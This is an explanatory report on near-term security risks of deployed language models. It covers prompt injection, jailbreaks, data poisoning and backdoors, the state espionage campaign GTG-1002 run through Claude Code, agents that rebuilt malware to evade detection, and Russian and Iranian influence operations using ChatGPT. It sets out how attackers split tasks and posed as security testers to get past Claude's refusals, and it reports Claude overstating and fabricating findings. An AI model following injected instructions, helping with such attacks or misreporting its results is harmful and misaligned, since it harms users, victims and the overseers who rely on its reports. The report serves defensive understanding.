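# Near-term security risks of deployed language models: state misuse, manipulated models, attacks on AI systems, and monitoring

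## What a deployed language model consists of and who can attack it

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next given the tokens so far. Companies sell access to these models as chatbots, coding tools and office assistants. Some people use these products to do harm, and others tamper with them or break into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, treats AI both as a tool for attackers and as a target.

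A deployed system consists of a language model in real use and its instructions, data sources, tools, memory and access credentials. Attackers seldom target the model alone, and many security problems start where these parts connect.

### One request through an office assistant

An employee might ask an assistant that can read the company's email, "What did the printing firm want this week? Draft a reply." The software around the model does a lot of processing before the model receives this request.

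The software begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company running the model places before the user's messages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a helpful financial assistant and answer concisely. The employee's message comes next, and then the software looks for relevant material. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant of this kind, consults the organisation's own data before it sends anything to the model, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings and the open web among the sources Copilot can use. For the printing firm, the software might find three emails and a confidential spreadsheet of prices.

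Text from these documents goes into the prompt. Microsoft restricts the search to what the employee can already open, which keeps the employee out of colleagues' files. But a stranger's email can still end up in the same prompt as the employee's own spreadsheet. EchoLeak, a flaw through which an email could make an assistant leak data, relied on this. Many assistants also have a memory, which consists of notes that the software saved from earlier conversations and adds to the prompt.

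The model then produces text. Sometimes that text is a tool call, a short passage in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs, such as a calendar search for Thursday. The model cannot open a calendar itself, so the surrounding software runs the search and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. An agent asked to settle a printing bill, for instance, would find the invoice, compare it with the order and write to the accounts department. Because each result becomes part of the next input, a sentence planted early can steer every later step.

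Finally, Copilot runs security and compliance checks on the answer and returns it to the employee. NIST points out that this stage is also open to attack, because software may insert a model's output into a web page or run it as a command without anyone looking at it.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The model receives the system prompt, the employee's question, the emails and the calendar entry as a single sequence of tokens. Developers use role tags to label each passage as coming from the system, the user or a tool. These tags are meant to determine how much authority each passage has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a system prompt outranks a user's message, and that the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than as commands. But the tags are part of the same sequence as everything else, so a malicious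 tool result can imitate them, as *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) observes.

Ye and colleagues tested how much role tags matter inside a model by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, so that a probe could learn only the trace left by the tag itself. They then gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with no tags and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text, so the result depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the tags. Attacks succeeded more often when the model confused roles in this way. Across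 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion to 70% where they showed the most.

SQL injection is an earlier version of this problem. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a query before the visitor's input arrives, so the database cannot interpret the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places SQL injection and prompt injection in the same family of flaws, but explains that the SQL solution does not work for prompt injection because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates code from data.

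David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In one example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model does not distinguish instructions from data, because internally there is "only ever 'next token'", so a complete fix may never come.

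Delimiters, role labels and written warnings help, but they are not a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's architecture instead. A model represents each token *x* as a list of numbers, its embedding *E(x)*. *ASIDE* uses *E(x)* when the token belongs to an instruction and *R·E(x)* when it belongs to data, where *R* is a fixed rotation. The same token therefore has a different embedding in each role from the first layer on. Compared with models that had only delimiters and a written explanation, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

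Reducing the figure to zero would require perfect prevention, which *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves is impossible in an architecture where instructions and data share one representation and nothing enforces their separation. The proof does not cover designs that enforce this separation. For the models that companies run today, it is more practical to limit what a deceived model can do. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading strangers' emails would then have no access to the company's files or outgoing mail, which would make it safer but much less useful.

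### Misuse, manipulation and attack

The first possible attacker is the user. The employee, or a criminal with a subscription, might ask the assistant for a hundred letters that pretend to come from a bank. This is misuse, and the model's training to refuse such requests is one barrier against it. A user can try to get past that barrier with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a network security expert specialising in routers, and who presented their search for exploitable flaws as a security audit.

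Customers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A rival firm might send the office assistant a million business letters to answer and train its own model on the replies. Developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert copying on an industrial scale without permission.

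In a case of manipulation, the employee is honest, but someone has altered what the model does, and the employee cannot easily tell. One method is data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A dishonest printing firm could fill websites with invented praise for itself, in the hope that the next model recommends it. NIST describes another way to poison data. Publishers of training data often distribute lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

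The developer can manipulate the model without a break-in, since it can retrain the model or rewrite its system prompt at any time. A government can also order the developer to do either.

The third danger comes from outsiders who attack the system around the model. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This is possible because the model receives the user's instructions and the other content as a single token sequence. In the office, the attack could be an email from the printing firm with an invisible line asking for the price spreadsheet. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where users type the hostile instructions themselves. Keeping "prompt injection" for other people's text has the advantage of distinguishing these attacks, which target the user, from jailbreaks, in which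 the user is the attacker.

Outsiders also steal credentials. An API key is a secret string that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. If a programmer leaves the assistant's key in public code, anyone who finds it can run up charges on the company's account. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing power that the owner pays for, and avoid detection because the activity appears under the owner's name. Its report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, causing it to reveal the vendor's keys for several companies' models. The attack began as prompt injection and became misuse when the group used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and others.

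Each of these acts requires control over some part of the system. NIST distinguishes control over training data, over queries, over the outside resources a model retrieves, and over the model itself. In the office example, control is divided roughly as follows.

| Who | What they control | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The messages to the assistant | Jailbreak it, or distil it |
| Third-party author | Emails, files and web pages that the assistant retrieves or that developers collect for training | Inject instructions, or poison the training data |
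| Supplier | Datasets, ready-made models, plug-ins | Deliver a model with a backdoor |
| Developer, or the company running the assistant | Training, system prompt, filters, logs | Change the answers for every user at once |
| Government | Laws and orders binding the developer; its own staff and contractors | Have a topic suppressed, or use an ordinary account for espionage |

### What the evidence can show

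Much of the public record of misuse comes from developers' reports on accounts they have banned. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators examine suspicious activity flagged by detection tools, staff, partners or public sources. They establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it, and the company bans the account. Such reports are based on the user's actual requests, in the order they were made, which is why *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates provider logs as the clearest and most detailed source on how attackers use AI.

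But a developer can see only what happens on its own platform. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware doesn't appear in any developer's logs, and if an attacker divides the work among several providers, each sees only part of it. The published cases are also little evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel, and even a larger set, such as the 832 banned accounts it has analysed, includes only people its automated safeguards and investigators caught. Claims about uplift (the extra speed, scale or depth an attacker gains from AI) need a comparison with the same attacker working without AI, which logs don't provide.

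Developers also have a commercial interest in what they report. The market research firm Forrester, in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, defends these disclosures as useful but also calls them marketing, written to show customers that the vendor noticed the abuse and stopped it. The commercial interest is most direct when a developer accuses a competitor of copying its model. This interest doesn't make the reports false, but outsiders can rarely check them against the logs.

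Investigators on the victim's side start from the damage. They can establish how the intruder got in and what was stolen, which a model provider may never learn. Whether the attacker used AI is harder to establish, and investigators often have to infer it from what the attacker left behind. Google Threat Intelligence Group did this with a criminal group's program for getting past two-factor login. Because the code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score, the analysts concluded with high confidence that the group had used some AI model, probably not Gemini. Many incidents never reach this stage. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) observes that attacks on AI agents have produced a large academic literature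 but relatively few documented incidents. The attacks may be rare, or victims may be missing them or not reporting them.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing records because the researchers stage the attack themselves. They can repeat it, vary one condition at a time and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. But the rate is specific to the set-up. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary malicious command in a web page, it worked 0 to 2% of the time on all but one of the models they tried. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested newer models controlling robot arms and found that instructions planted in emails and other inputs succeeded in 82 to 91% of cases, with no model refusing or asking for confirmation. Neither figure measures how often anyone attempts these attacks outside a laboratory.

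## State espionage run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days the company traced the activity, banned accounts as it found them, and notified organisations the users had attacked. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes a spying operation in which people picked the targets and Claude did most of the hacking. The company believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human involvement.

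Anthropic named the attackers GTG-1002, though it calls them GTG-10002 in its September 2026 report. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it has caught abusing AI. In the announcement accompanying its 2025 report, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday.

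Activity during office hours is weak evidence, since anyone can imitate the pattern. Klein had further evidence that he could not disclose, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

### How people and agents divided the work

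The attackers' main piece of engineering was a framework, a program built around Claude Code. Within it, Claude split the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to sub-agents, which were other instances of Claude. One sub-agent might look for weaknesses in a network while another checked whether a password worked. The framework recorded progress, started each stage when the previous one was complete, and combined results from sessions spread over several days.

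Splitting the work also helped the group jailbreak Claude, getting around its safety training with many requests that could each look harmless. Security testers have ordinary reasons to scan a server or check a password, and a sub-agent given only one such task had no information about the larger attack. The operators also falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

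People stepped in mainly where one stage led to the next:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the target and supplied the cover story |
| Mapping | Catalogued the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding weaknesses | Tested systems, wrote attack code and reported the results | Reviewed the report and approved the break-in |
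| Moving through the network | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

In one of the report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and, after a person approved, breaking in and looking around. The operator spent two to ten minutes on the same job. In another, Claude spent two to six hours stealing data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

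### The estimate of 80 to 90%

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than a person could type. Anthropic first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic treats as a sign that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

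These traces are good evidence that software was driving the work, but weaker evidence for the percentage. The report does not say whether it measures hours, tasks or decisions, and the result depends on which one is counted. In the two examples above, the operator accounts for about 1% to 14% of the combined working time, mostly below the 10 to 20% of "total effort" that Anthropic assigns to people. The human share would be much larger if one counted decisions, because people approved the break-ins and chose what to steal.

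The estimate also leaves out building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Klein thinks the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. His figure is the closest thing to a measure of uplift in the case, but it is only an experienced investigator's judgement.

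### Thirty targets and a handful of breaches

The group attacked roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions without giving an exact number. According to its report, the confirmed victims included major technology corporations and government agencies. The opening of the CyberScoop article mistakenly counts all 30 organisations as breached.

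Claude's errors slowed the attackers down. The model frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which took up human time that the framework was meant to save. According to CyberScoop, when Claude searched a target for weaknesses, it returned a list of what it had found, and the attack did not continue until a person had reviewed the list.

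In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, suggests that these errors may explain why so few attacks succeeded. Well-defended targets would also produce a low success rate, and Anthropic does not report how many findings were false or how much time the operators lost to them.

### GTG-20006: malware that agents rebuilt after detection

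Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several newer operations. It attributes one of them, GTG-20006, more cautiously than Anthropic attributed GTG-1002, and gives no confidence level. One operator is a Russian speaker whose methods and targets are "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage". Anthropic's assessment fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

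The investigators counted more than 20 organisations that appeared in the group's plans, reconnaissance or live attacks, whether or not they were breached. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, writes less precisely that the campaign hit all of them. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the product's design, including details of an unannounced model. To reach some of its targets indirectly, it compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

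The group's most distinctive use of AI was keeping its malware hidden. Security products recognise malicious programs partly by signatures, which are descriptions of files that defenders have seen before. Attackers normally have to rewrite their tools when a new signature appears, and defenders count on the time and skill this takes. GTG-20006 had AI agents do the rewriting. Some agents monitored whether security products had begun to flag the malware. When they had, agents repeatedly modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The new version then went onto a server, ready for the next attack.

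Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", evade a detection faster than defenders can deploy one. The qualification is important because the report gives no figures for how long attackers took to rebuild a program or how long a rebuilt program stayed hidden.

People were more involved in the attacks than in the GTG-1002 campaign. A human made each targeting decision, and the operators improved the written instructions behind the automated workflows when necessary. Some routine work ran unattended, such as scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files.

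### GTG-10007: an automated search for new flaws

Anthropic attributes GTG-10007 to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Otto writes that the two students ran the operation, while Anthropic describes a larger team that included them.

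The company calls this a sustained espionage operation and notes that some of the material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a government sponsor. Whether there was one remains unclear, because the operators used automated systems against organisations around the world but carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China, which would be a strange priority for a foreign intelligence operation.

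The group targeted roughly 50 organisations in fields such as education, energy, health care and finance, as well as several government agencies. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and gained access to a retailer's live systems. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

The group also ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry, an automated search for unreported software flaws. Its agents examined the software of network and security products, proposed possible weaknesses, and wrote exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. They tested the exploits on copies of the software in the group's own laboratory and revised them until they worked. In a month, one such workflow produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls possible zero-days,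 flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists. The group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product in its laboratory.

A separate set of 13 agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including pages from US military websites. Another program summarised and scored what they found. These agents and the search for flaws both kept running while the operators were away.

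These later cases suggest that groups like GTG-1002 used Claude because they found it useful enough to accept the risk of a ban. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected a different motive. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model and avoided an American company that was likely to catch it, so she thought the hackers might have wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. But GTG-20006 also used Claude, and it went to great lengths to stay hidden, even suppressing read receipts in the WhatsApp accounts it took over.

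### exploit_agent and the public attack frameworks

People still made some of the important decisions in all three Claude campaigns. On 16 November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report, written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, about exploit_agent, a system that did not wait for human decisions. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google had for the first time seen attackers "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". The researchers found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet.

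exploit_agent used security updates as its raw material. When a software company fixes a flaw, the difference between the old code and the new code is a clue to what was wrong. The system compared the two versions, inferred the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it automatically, using several language models along the way. Such flaws are n-days, meaning that they are already public or fixed but remain open on every machine whose owner has not installed the update.

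The server also held data from victims and scripts for the later stages of an intrusion. The data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* cautions that these do not reliably show where the operator came from. Google named neither the operator nor the victims, and it is unclear how many French sites the operator breached. More importantly, according to NDTV's account, Google did not establish that an exploit from this automated attack system was used to steal the data.

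SiliconANGLE reported that as recently as September 2026 Google had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. But Anthropic's report from the same month describes a criminal group whose agents attacked live web applications without human supervision. The exploit_agent case, which Google called a "first", was therefore the first that Google itself had seen, and possibly the first to automate the whole path from a software update to an attack.

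Building such a system has become much easier since 2025, when Klein considered the framework the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation. Attackers can now download PentAGI, CAIRN, ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI or HexStrike AI, all open-source frameworks for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). These frameworks coordinate several agents and adjust each step to the results of the last. According to ynet, PentAGI is designed to make this work easier for inexperienced users. Anthropic found that such frameworks provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build, and that several of the criminal and political groups it investigated used them.

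Google has also seen these frameworks used in real attacks. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that attackers used CAIRN against the US aerospace industry, and that someone scanned many organisations in Asia with a modified version of PentAGI between late August and early October 2026. State-linked groups can still fail to build a framework from scratch. CyberInsider describes a China-linked espionage group that tried to design its own attack agent but, as far as Google could tell, never got beyond the attempt.

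For now these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", according to Google's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. They generate conspicuous traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. This is a serious drawback for spies who hope to stay inside a network for months, though it may not matter to a thief who needs only a few hours. Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

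### Zero-day counts and known flaws

Google counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Published flaws and exploits of all kinds nearly doubled between January and August, according to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*.

In its annual review, Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 from the previous five years. A full year at 11 a month would bring 132, well above that range. But much of the rise may come from August alone. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten. Google can also count only the zero-days that someone detects and discloses, and its totals do not separate flaws attackers found with AI from those they found without it.

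Most attackers don't need a zero-day. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Hindustan Times that they are "still going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. For example, two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, became public in August 2026, and security researchers had working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker began a campaign with hundreds of AI agents.

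The security firm GreyNoise found that the campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to NDTV. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first successful break-in in just under four hours, too fast for an organisation that normally waits a week or two to install updates.

AI has also produced many exploits that do not work. After fixes for the programming language PHP came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of broken exploit demonstrations appeared online, most of them probably written by AI. They are harmless in themselves, but defenders still have to check them.

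### The dispute over uplift

A month before Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gave a much less alarming account of AI-assisted hacking. It found no new tactics in the cases OpenAI had investigated, and no evidence that OpenAI's models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. One case involved a Russian-speaking malware developer and another a group working in Korean. In a third, Chinese-speaking users whose activity had the hallmarks of work for Chinese intelligence used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and debug their tools. OpenAI judged these users technically competent but unsophisticated. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so attackers asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

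The two companies were looking at different kinds of use. OpenAI's users got text and code from a chatbot and carried out any attack themselves, whereas GTG-1002 had Claude run the attack. Whether AI gives attackers new abilities is also a different question from how much labour it saves them. A tool that offers an expert nothing new can still do the work of nine of the expert's colleagues. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique, but argued that AI had changed the economics of attacks. By October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also described a change in the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity. Both companies now accept that AI saves attackers labour, but how much it saves remains uncertain.

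There are also early signs of new capability, including GTG-10007's collection of possible zero-days and a criminal program for getting past two-factor login that Google traced to an AI model. SiliconANGLE describes the program as the first confirmed case of criminals building a working zero-day exploit with AI. OpenAI's 2025 finding is also about weaker models than the company has now. OpenAI places its newer GPT-6 Cyber in its "Critical" risk category, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. A model in this category can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI is restricting GPT-6 Cyber to organisations that do authorised defensive work.

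Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's 2025 report. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, objected that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic's report also states that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Lawfare replied that this is to be expected. A group that can break in with free software has little reason to write its own, and its use of familiar tools does not show how much labour Claude saved.

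Beaumont also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the tools they used. Murray explains that other organisations can search their systems for these traces to learn whether the same group has attacked them. Without the indicators, a possible victim of GTG-1002 had no way to check. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners but did not want to release them publicly.

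In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for the Russian-linked GTG-20006 and several criminal groups. Its chapter on hacking mentions the Chinese campaign of 2025 only in passing and lists no indicators for it. The GTG-20006 case also has some outside support, because in July 2026 Microsoft had already described the same method of attacking hotel guests. Outsiders therefore have more evidence to check for GTG-20006 than for the more famous Chinese campaign.

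However, indicators cannot settle the argument over uplift. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the 2025 attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the model's output was. Answering her would require prompts, code samples and records of failures, which Anthropic has not published for GTG-1002. Even for detection, the indicators for GTG-20006 may not stay useful for long, because any that describe its malware could go out of date the next time its agents rebuild the files.

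## State propaganda and surveillance with ChatGPT and Claude

Governments and their contractors also use language models to influence public opinion and monitor their critics. In an influence operation, people try to sway a public debate while hiding who they are, for instance by posing as journalists or ordinary citizens. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts in Russia and Iran that supported two such operations, which it named Dark Clark (Russian) and Bogus Bylines (Iranian).

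Claude carried out most of the attack in the GTG-1002 campaign, whereas the people behind these two operations used ChatGPT mainly for office work. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI did not identify the ultimate operators of either one, so government involvement is unproven.

### Dark Clark: a research centre with real researchers

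The Russian group ran an organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators used the name of its fictitious head, "Mia Clark", to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, and OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many with original research. The evidence suggests that the researchers did not know they were working for Russians.

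OpenAI learned about the centre because the operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports that discussed salaries, hiring and firing. OpenAI's investigators concluded from these details that the group probably controlled the centre, rather than just working for it or watching it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian account of the case.

The operation's most visible results came from hoaxes. The operators said they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian nationalist movement before and during the Second World War. Many Ukrainians admire him, and many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish outlet then covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament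 responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Ukrainian news site Glavcom describes a similar trick in Ecuador. The operators claimed that a forged email had persuaded schools to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found Ecuadorian news reports that matched the story and a denial from the education ministry. The group also circulated a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

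During protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company warned in another fake recording that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it publicly.

The group used ChatGPT to write some of its forgeries, including fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*) and, according to other accounts of OpenAI's findings, scripts for audio recordings. But the operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that they were looking for a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this helped get them caught.

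The reports are also unreliable. In some sessions the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. For example, they claimed credit for a fabricated story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Researchers had already linked that story to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the organisation of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group.

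This may mean that the operators were stealing credit from Politology, or that they belonged to it. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but OpenAI could not determine whether the same people ran Politology and the operation. This matters for attribution because leaked documents published by the journalism network Forbidden Stories indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service took over Politology after Prigozhin's death.

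The operators often claim other people's work, which also leaves some doubt about the Peruvian hoax. News coverage can confirm that a school held an event about Bandera, but it is weaker evidence that a forged email from Russia prompted it. CNA therefore describes Dark Clark as the first operation OpenAI had found that "likely" led politicians to comment in public.

### Bogus Bylines: articles by seven invented journalists

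The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen online outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They were published under the names of seven invented writers, including "Ervin B. Hoskins" and "Sophia Gonzalez", whose biographies usually listed the United States as their home. One name, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped in March, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

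According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft of an article and asked it to compare the text with a publication's submission requirements and suggest edits. After approving the changes, they asked it for an email pitching the piece to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote the biography of one of the journalists.

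The operators already had drafts, and it is unclear who or what wrote them, so Digital Trends slightly overstates AI's role when it calls the results "AI-generated articles". According to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, OpenAI cautioned that its models had not generated everything the two operations placed in the press.

The articles got published in different ways. The publisher of the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida newspaper, did not check one writer's identity because the article came from PeaceVoice, an organisation the paper had worked with for years. Middle East Monitor, a London-based site with nearly two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers and later took down the ones OpenAI had identified. Another article appeared in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and post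 without prior staff review, so the writer did not have to deceive an editor.

The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which did much worse. More than two dozen series of hostile replies in Persian targeted posts by Iran International, a television channel based in Britain. The comments OpenAI found typically got single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many from the operation's own accounts.

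The group's internal reports made its reach look greater because the group counted views of the posts it commented on and left out the figures for the comments themselves. By this method, one unread reply to a post with a million views would count as a million views.

A contractor would have a good reason to produce such figures, and OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a company running a campaign for hire, though it could not identify the company or its client. VOA's headline, *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles*, therefore claims more than OpenAI established. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* points out that the findings do not show that the Iranian government directed the operation.

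### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI placed Dark Clark in category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The categories are roughly as follows.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Example |
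|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform and among its own accounts | Chinese-linked posts about American data centres |
| 2 | It uses several platforms but real users do not pass it on, or it spreads among real users on one platform | The comments from Bogus Bylines |
| 3 | Real users pick it up on several platforms | A Russian front institute in Israel, at the low end |
| 4 | News media outside the operation carry it | The articles from Bogus Bylines |
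| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it or respond to it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | None of the cases here |

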